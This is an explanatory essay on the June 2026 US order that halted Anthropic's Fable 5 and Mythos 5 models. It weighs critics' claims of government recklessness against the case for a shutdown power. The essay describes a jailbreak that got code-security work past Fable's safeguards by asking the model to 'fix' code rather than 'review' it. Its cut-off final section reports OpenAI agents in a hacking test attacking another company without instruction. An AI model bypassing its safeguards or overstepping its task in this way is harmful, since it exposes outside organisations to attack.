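# Shutting Down Advanced AI Models: The Charge of Recklessness and the Case for Government Power

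## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to them without a licence. Officials acted after hearing that users could get past the measures meant to keep Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

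Both models are very good at finding weaknesses in software, which attackers want to exploit and defenders want to repair first. The order therefore raises the question of who may switch off a model that may be dangerous but is also useful for defence, and on what evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected to the order but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a fair and open process. Much of the dispute is therefore about how such a power should work and whether the facts of June 2026 justified using it.

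### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are hosted models, which means they run on computers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet, and the provider can cut off access at any moment. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines, so nobody can recall it afterwards.

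A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Searching for vulnerabilities is dual use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence. Defenders, who find and fix flaws and protect computer systems, often ask a model the same questions an intruder would. A model's danger therefore depends on its uplift, which is what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. A Mythos-class model has the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos line, and Fable 5 is a Mythos-class model with safeguards.

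Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse of a model. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Because of this "safety margin", an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still reaches only harmless tasks. The margin also means that ordinary programmers have some legitimate requests refused. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

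A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, which may or may not be harmful, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that the known jailbreaks unblocked only behaviour within the safety margin. It also concedes that the industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. The company therefore had no outside measure to support its description of the jailbreaks as "narrow" in June.

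### Project Glasswing and the release of Fable 5

Anthropic did not release its first Mythos model to the public. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

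The company's findings explain both the restriction and the programme. It reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

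Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. Verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now took longer than finding them. The company announced that day that it would extend the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It also wrote, a week before it released Fable 5, that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

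The foreign expansion had already caused trouble with Washington. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Washington Post, says that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order. But a source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had revoked the access without any such threat. According to the Post, the National Security Agency, which handles US signals intelligence, was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, officials were discussing export controls before anyone reported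 the jailbreak.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Officials deny that this dispute influenced the June order.

Also on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered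 export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said officials had nonetheless made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test. Officials later accused the company of failing to "honor" the order. When Fable 5 came out, though, the agencies still had more than seven weeks to produce the framework, and taking part was to be optional.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described Fable 5 as the first model of its class open to the public. When a request to Fable 5 touches certain sensitive topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic estimated at launch that this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through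 Project Glasswing. The company reported that its staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. It also warned that no safeguard was likely to stop every jailbreak.

### From Amazon's report to the end of the controls

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. In the days after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers tested it and found prompts that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they urged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Two sources familiar with Amazon gave Herrera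 and Nolan this account. Jassy reached Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The order that followed covered only Anthropic. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration.

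Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The order was an export control, a legal rule that requires a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. It was about as broad as such a rule can be, since Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The wording comes from a copy that Bloomberg News obtained, reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for a breach.

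The letter's text left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access because the "deemed export" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because Anthropic would have had to distinguish Americans from foreign nationals inside the country, and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The rule also applied to the company's own foreign employees. Since the order took effect immediately, Anthropic shut off both models for all users by about 10 p.m. and left its other models running.

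Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that the company "chose" to remove the models completely, while Anthropic says removal was the only way to comply. The difference matters less than it seems, because both sides say officials had spent part of that Friday calling the company to ask it to take the model down. The company did so only after it received the letter.

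Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. The first relief came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners and dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for recipients on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained subject to the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms and the list, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from the letter.

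The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during routine programming. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and a team for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had been about ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic had so far restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations and was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

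### Two accounts of June 12

Most of what is public about that Friday's calls comes from unnamed people with an interest in how the story is told. The two named sources are Anthropic, which released a statement that night, and David Sacks, who posted on X the next day. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers and formerly led the administration's AI policy. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. Sacks presented the post as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least part of it is second-hand.

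| Point in dispute | Administration side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the letter | Officials spoke with the company for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to pull the model (official to Axios) | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave 90 minutes to take both models down (source to Axios); it had never before mentioned a national security threat (source to Nolan) |
| Whether Anthropic refused a fix | Amodei declined either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model (Sacks, in Tom's Hardware) | The company never refused to fix anything (source to Fox Business) |
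| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (official to Fox Business) | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes (source to Fox Business) |
| Evidence | A trusted partner had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities (Sacks, in Tom's Hardware) | The first call contained no details, and by that night officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (Fox Business; Anthropic) |
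| Chinese access to Mythos | Suspicion of it was part of the reason for the order (person familiar with the matter, to Albergotti) | Officials did not raise it in these conversations (spokesperson to Albergotti) |

The two sides' accounts of the alleged refusal may be closer than they sound. Both agree that Amodei played down the jailbreak, as Anthropic's own statement did that night. Bove, citing Politico, adds that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Sacks, however, conflates declining to withdraw the model with declining to repair it. Anthropic probably could not have completed a full repair within 90 minutes, since the new classifier took more than two weeks of work, but it could have paused access. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened had Anthropic "moved to fix or pause access". By that account, the government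 objected to the company's attitude as much as to any particular answer. It is not known whether Anthropic offered to start on a fix that afternoon.

The accounts of the warning are harder to reconcile. In one, officials were on the phone to Anthropic for hours early on Friday, while in another the company first heard of a national security threat at 1 p.m. Both could be true if the earlier calls were about something vaguer or went to other people. Call records would settle the question. People on Anthropic's side are the source for the 90-minute deadline, though none of the officials in these reports disputes it. If the timing is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. and the letter followed almost three hours later, which left time to argue but hardly enough to examine the evidence together.

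Anthropic may have known what the complaint was about even if the government gave it no details of the evidence. Amazon had already told Anthropic of its finding, and by Friday night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. It is unclear what other evidence officials had. The published accounts do not name the five other companies that called. It is also unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative, because a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

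Bloomberg reported that Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though it cited laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Reuters, in a report Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, treated that risk as his reason and mentioned China and Russia. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named a type of danger without giving the facts behind it, which is roughly how Anthropic described the letter. A press article from the following week, on Rep. Liccardo's office website, noted that the government had still given no official public explanation.

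There were several unofficial explanations for the order, and each implied a different condition for lifting it. Sacks wanted the jailbreak patched. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks. If the concern was suspected Chinese access to Mythos, the remedy would have been a tighter partner list, and patching Fable 5 would not have helped.

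It is also unclear what the government had agreed to before the launch. One source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had received several notices of the release and had not objected. Two days later, the company's position was that it had explicit approval, which an official who had only stayed silent could fairly dispute. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the decision to impose the controls and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

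## The case that withdrawing the models was reckless

Few critics of the June order denied that AI models can help attackers. Their complaint was that the government had taken a tool away from the people who repair software and gained very little protection by doing so. The chief technology officer of Mozilla, Raffi Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called the shutdown reckless within days. The argument has four steps:

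1. Defenders must find and fix flaws in software before attackers exploit them.
2. The best AI models make that work much faster.
3. Attackers have other models, and they do not obey government orders.
4. Withdrawing the best models therefore costs defenders more than it costs attackers.

### The open letter of June 14

Two days after the order, a group of security professionals put this case to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in an open letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook and now chief product officer of the AI security start-up Corridor, organised the letter. AI Village, which has run public tests of AI safeguards at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft it.

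The list of signatories grew quickly. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 on the evening of Sunday, June 14. The count was 54 the next morning (Poireault, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and about 100 by that afternoon (Kahn, *‘Fix this code’*, 2026). Later that week SC Media counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, Sandra McLeod, head of security at Zoom, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer.

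The letter describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into exploits, but "not uniquely good". It says the bypass that alarmed officials only let users review code for security problems, which other American models and at least one Chinese model could also do. The signatories wrote that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future.

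They also set four conditions for any regulation of AI. It should rest on scientific evaluation, with input from industry and academia. It should be made through a democratic rule-making process. Agencies should enforce it openly and fairly, and give companies time to fix problems. It should go no further than public safety requires. If Anthropic's side is right that officials allowed 90 minutes to take the models down, the June order left no time for a fix.

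### The four steps and the objections to them

Hardly anyone disputes that defenders are racing to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* points out that the time between the report of a flaw and its first exploitation has been shrinking, and that many independent developers now rely on AI coding agents to keep up. In August, more than 100 companies wrote in a letter that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all sell the models that such an effort would use.

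It is less clear that defenders lack ways to find flaws. Before the order, Anthropic had written that flaws now took longer to fix than to find, and Krikorian agrees that the shortage is of people who can sort reports by urgency and write patches. A model that only found more flaws would add to the backlog. The critics answer that these models also write patches and tests. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos added that defenders need the models to detect and respond to attacks automatically, because patching alone will probably not be enough.

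Stamos says that AI overtook nearly all human bug finders in 2025. He would still prefer a handful of specialists, but they are very expensive and may take weeks or months to find one bug, whereas a company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips and power for. This is hard to reconcile with the letter's other claims. The letter calls the models "the best" when defenders lose them but "not uniquely good" when attackers might gain them. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". Korman also noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing.

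Stamos resolves much of this by distinguishing between the two models. He thinks Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs and especially strong at writing working exploits. A user can give it the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, let it search for hours and then ask for a complete attack. Fable would not do that, and Amazon did not claim to have made it do so. Stamos says GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older Opus models will, without any bypass, provide what Amazon got from Fable.

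This makes the argument consistent, but the letter went further and denied that Mythos-class models were unique even at "weaponizing exploits". Anthropic contradicted that on June 30, when it wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The letter also says, jokingly, that Fable's safeguards were so aggressive that they amused security people on launch day. If the safeguards were that strict, defenders could use Fable for only part of their work, mainly the fixing, testing and automation that the safeguards allowed.

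The order was addressed to Anthropic, and once the company had switched off a hosted model, criminals lost it along with everyone else. This weakens the argument of Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, who told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. How much a shutdown hinders attackers depends on how good their alternatives are. If other models trail by some months, a shutdown might delay attackers by that long, and Krikorian concedes that an export control can buy "friction and time, which is worth something". Stamos expects freely available Chinese models to be well past Mythos within a year, but says that for now the government should worry about the ability to create working exploits.

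So both men accept that there may be a gap worth protecting. They answer that the gap lies in complete attacks, which nobody had publicly shown Fable producing, and that only vetted organisations had Mythos 5. That is a good answer for Fable, but a weaker one for Mythos if officials were right to suspect that China had gained access to it.

Even if attackers have good alternatives, defenders can also switch to GPT-5.5 or to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic left running. The critics therefore need to explain why switching hurts defenders more than attackers. Krikorian argues that openness has usually favoured defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated. Stamos argues that switching is hard for companies because most have no backup provider, and those that do have rarely tested how their systems behave on a weaker model. An attacker who needs one working exploit has less to rebuild than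 a company does.

William Wright, chief executive of Closed Door Security, did not sign the letter but told Poireault something similar. Wright thought the government's reaction suggested that the worry about jailbreaks was real, but said that such an abrupt cut-off "creates chaos". In June, though, users had had little time to come to depend on Fable. Stamos himself said it was lucky that the model had been out so briefly, and that pulling Opus 4.8 instead would have caused serious outages around the world. His point about switching costs therefore applies better to a future shutdown of an established model than to this shutdown.

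### Finding, fixing and testing as one skill

Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, makes a more technical argument. Anthropic had privately asked her to review the research paper on the bypass, which she describes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 declined when they told it to "review the code for security issues", but it produced patches when they told it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the models' output into test scripts for the patches through several manual steps.

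Moussouris argues that these were ordinary defensive requests. A model must find a flaw before it can fix it, and to check the fix, a developer needs a test that triggers the flaw in the old code but not in the new code. Such a test can come close to a "proof of concept", which is code showing that someone could exploit the flaw. Stamos told Axios that Fable's ability to write proofs of concept seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. If finding, fixing and testing are one skill, an AI developer cannot remove the part that helps attackers and keep the rest. Moussouris had seen this problem before, when she helped renegotiate international export rules whose broad wording accidentally covered defensive work.

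An attacker can use the same skill, as Kahn notes. Someone could give the model another organisation's open-source code, ask for a fix and learn from the patch where the vulnerability is. Moussouris answers that defenders gain more from the skill than attackers do, and that every capable model has it. She needs that answer because, if the skill were dangerous enough, the fact that it cannot be divided would be a reason to withhold all of it.

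Moussouris also denies that there was any bypass. In a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she calls Fable's behaviour "the model working as intended". Anthropic, however, called the technique a bypass that had reached into the safety margin. Moussouris may be right that the safeguards should have allowed this work, but Anthropic had not designed them to.

Moussouris therefore predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. The classifier that Anthropic trained during the shutdown partly tests this prediction. It blocked that particular technique almost completely, but it also caused more false alarms, as she expected. Anthropic gave no figure for these extra refusals. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which it says could find the same flaws, so the loss to defenders may be modest. Moussouris could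 fairly reply that blocking one technique doesn't remove the skill, and that someone may find another way to ask.

### The argument from precedent

In its statement of June 12, Anthropic objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, applying that standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that perfect resistance is probably impossible for now.

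AI Village called weak guardrails a fundamental limitation of language models and said that no government could consistently demand perfect resistance. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Kevin Frazier (2026) argued that the law should treat like cases alike. If advanced hacking ability justified the order, he wrote, other developers should have been receiving letters too. Stamos said that Anthropic was in trouble over its protection against the requests in question, while its competitor's model, GPT-5.5, had no such protection.

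The administration could argue that no other model had reached Mythos's level. On that view, the standard would be a jailbreak of a Mythos-class model, which would exclude GPT-5.5. Officials stressed what the underlying model could do, while critics stressed what the bypass had obtained from it. The officials' approach makes sense if a small gap in the safeguards suggests larger ones. If not, a narrow bypass of a powerful model is no more dangerous than an ordinary request to a weaker one.

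David Sacks suggested another possible standard when he said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, which Anthropic's side denies. A rule requiring developers to fix known jailbreaks would not halt the industry, since developers could comply with it. The government never published the standard it applied, so Anthropic's argument depends on a guess about what it was. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* identifies that secrecy as the precedent. American developers have learned that the government can suspend their main products with little warning, under unpublished criteria.

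Anthropic's own premises could also count against it. The company expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, and AI Village says that safeguards offer only limited protection in the long term. For a model with truly dangerous abilities, that could be a reason not to release it at all. Anthropic replies that it does not rely on any single barrier. It tries to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to develop, and it watches for attacks so it can stop them quickly. To support that monitoring, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says hurts it with customers. Whether this is enough depends on how much damage an attacker could do before Anthropic noticed.

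### What the signatories stood to gain and what they had read

Many of the people who signed the letter sell security products or use AI models in their work. Stamos works for an AI security company, and others who signed work for Nvidia, which makes the chips that run the models, and for Google, which develops its own models. Mozilla, where Krikorian works, had early access to Mythos Preview and used it to fix bugs in Firefox. Moussouris has said Anthropic is not paying her, though her company's business is managing vulnerabilities.

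Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, made the most detailed accusation in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had published a paper warning companies to prepare for a "storm" of AI-driven attacks and build a "Mythos-ready" security programme. Ottenheimer found that Gadi Evron, Rich Mogull, Joshua Saxe and Moussouris had worked on that paper and then signed the June letter. He argues that in April they presented the ability as a new baseline for attack, which helped to sell training and consulting, and that by June they were presenting it as an ordinary defensive tool that other models also offered, which helped to get the product back.

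Part of this change is defensible. The same ability can help both sides, and Fable 5, with its safeguards, did not exist in April. Ottenheimer anticipates the reply that the April paper was about AI in general, and rejects it because the paper kept returning to one company's model. It is hard to see how anyone could believe both that Mythos had opened a new era of attacks and that Mythos-class models were nothing special. But the four are a small part of a list of more than 100, and we cannot tell from their inconsistency which position was wrong. The signatories' interests are a reason to check their technical claims against other evidence, especially the claim that there was no "real risk".

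The signatories also had little direct knowledge of the evidence. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and that her colleagues had signed without seeing it. She took this as a sign of how much the models mattered to them, since they were sure that "whatever the paper says", it could not justify the harm to defence. Their certainty is a weak basis for a claim about risk, because a sufficiently alarming paper could have justified that harm. In their favour, the signatories knew from their own work what other models could do, and they had descriptions of the technique from Moussouris and Anthropic. But Anthropic was a party to the dispute and had chosen Moussouris as its reviewer, so the signatories were relying on one side's account of the paper.

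An unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed Moussouris for another reason, telling Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat". That is irrelevant to whether she described the paper correctly. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department that issued the order.

### Critics of this order and opponents of any shutdown power

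Most of these critics would accept some government control over AI models. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, AI Village says states have a right to regulate their technologies, and Frazier wants Congress to write the rules. Stamos compares the order with the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground a Boeing aircraft. He accepts that power, but says Boeing would know why its aircraft was grounded and what it had to repair. He favors written rules that apply only to a model's ability to create complete, usable attacks, though he doubts regulating the main models will achieve much in the end, since anyone can download open-weight ones.

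The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, comes closer to a general objection. It fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and argues that "code is speech" protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It thinks limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns, but accepts that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI may eventually justify limited regulation.

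Thomas L. Knapp, who directs a libertarian centre for advocacy journalism, makes no such allowance. In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won’t Respect Freedom of Speech*, he argues that code is speech, that AI models are code, and that the government therefore "doesn't get to control them". He advises AI companies to leave the United States. His first premise comes from *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, an encryption case that people routinely misread, according to an article in Lawfare. On the article's reading, the court held only that being code does not stop something from being speech, which leaves open whether a particular piece of code is speech. Even if AI models were speech, Knapp's conclusion would not follow, because courts allow some restrictions on protected speech when the government has a strong enough reason.

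Other versions of the constitutional argument are more careful. Barthold's *AI + 1A* (2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, relies on the right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which data to train on and which guardrails to set. He wrote it three months before the order, and it concerns protection for what models produce rather than orders to withdraw them. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to find cases that would establish the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI as protected expression, though he admits that national security will make this difficult. If such cases succeeded, a shutdown power would have to meet a much harder legal test, but it might still be possible.

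Other critics object specifically to mandatory shutdown mechanisms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the US cybersecurity agency CISA order frontier developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1993 government encryption chip with built-in official access, which researchers soon found outsiders could exploit. Attackers could likewise try to seize a shutdown mechanism and use it to disable banks or power grids. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new dangers to infrastructure and calls for rigorous testing and resilient systems instead.

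This objection is weaker for a hosted model, because its provider can already switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. A law that only set out when the government may order a shutdown would not need to add a new mechanism for attackers to exploit. But the CyberScoop article also criticizes the bill for giving CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and that criticism applies to a purely legal power as well.

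## The case for a government power to act fast

A provider can switch a harmless model back on after a mistaken suspension, but if officials leave a dangerous model running, attackers may do damage that nobody can undo. Officials will seldom have complete evidence when they have to choose, and the company that knows the model best makes money by keeping it available. Only a government can draw on secret intelligence and force a firm to comply. Supporters of a shutdown power conclude that the government should be able to order a pause before it finishes investigating.

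### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Victims of hacking can replace stolen passwords and rebuild infected machines, but they cannot retrieve data that an intruder has copied. An adversary may be able to copy a model too. Albergotti, who reported the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, noted that China could try to reproduce the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Switching Mythos off would stop further copying, but the group would keep whatever it already had. Anthropic's restrictions had already failed in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the model, according to Tom's Hardware.

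Suspected copying is a better reason to act fast than Amazon's finding, because every hour of access gives the copier more material. But there is little public evidence of copying. Albergotti wrote that it was unclear which organisation had gained access, how it had done so and how the White House knew.

Officials had more evidence about the jailbreak. The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings before the order, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient, according to the South Korean news site Digital Today. A US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that the government also ran its own tests. Neither report gives the results.

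According to The Decoder, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, acknowledges that a full investigation of misbehaviour by AI agents could take weeks or months. A government that always waited for one would often act too late. METR adds that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner, which limits the argument for acting on incomplete evidence. By the night of June 12, Anthropic said it had found that other public models could identify the same flaws without a bypass. If the company could make that comparison within a day, officials could probably have checked it before cutting off every user.

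### Who should judge the risk

Anthropic had a lot to lose by withdrawing its best models. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to the company, and David Sacks accused it of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Whether or not that was true, a company with so much to lose should not make the final decision on whether its product is safe.

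Commercial interest can also lead a company to exaggerate danger. The law professor Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* that warnings about a model's dangers can serve to advertise its power. Outsiders therefore have reason to check a developer's warnings as well as its reassurances.

Officials have interests of their own, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court. Nolan reports that Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Officials deny that the dispute played any part. But the conflict-of-interest argument supports giving the decision to someone independent, and it is not clear that a government in a dispute with the company is independent.

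The government has a clearer advantage in intelligence. A company can look for suspicious accounts, but it cannot intercept a foreign government's communications or learn what that government plans to do with a model. But keeping intelligence secret can delay the remedy. If officials had raised their suspicion of Chinese access, which Anthropic says they never did, the company could have searched its records for the suspected users. Anthropic's side says the company had already cut off one telecommunications firm at the government's request. Officials may have had sources to protect, but by keeping quiet they gave up the chance of a much narrower fix.

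### The charge that Anthropic was reckless

Sacks based much of the administration's case on Anthropic's own warnings. He said the company, which presented itself as putting safety first, had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious, so Anthropic was obliged to fix it or withdraw the model.

Sacks had criticized those warnings the previous October, when he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He could still argue that a company should act on what it says about its own product, whether or not others believe it. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic's warnings were about Mythos without safeguards, so the danger depends on how much of Mythos's ability the bypass exposed. Fox Business reported that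 the bypass "opened the full cyber abilities" of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws.

Officials accused Anthropic of recklessness on two different grounds. The first was that it released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one official told Axios. By that standard, almost any release would be reckless, since Anthropic says that every developer's safeguards have weaknesses. The accusation is also awkward for the government if, as Anthropic says, officials approved the launch.

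The other complaint, from the official who spoke of "recklessness" to Fox Business, was that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough after the warning. This is the stronger charge, because a developer that learns of a possible danger can at least pause while it checks. But the charge rests on phone calls that the two sides describe differently.

A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A few hours is a short time to try other options, but officials may have had few other legal tools. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so they had to adapt a law written for exports.

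That explains why officials used export rules better than it explains why the order was so broad. According to a US official's account in Axios, Amodei called Lutnick after receiving the letter and realised that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. On that account, officials intended a complete shutdown, and the loss of American users was not an unintended effect of the export rules.

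### The agents that left OpenAI's test

The best evidence for the supporters' case came a month later, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company without being told to. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well models can hack. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

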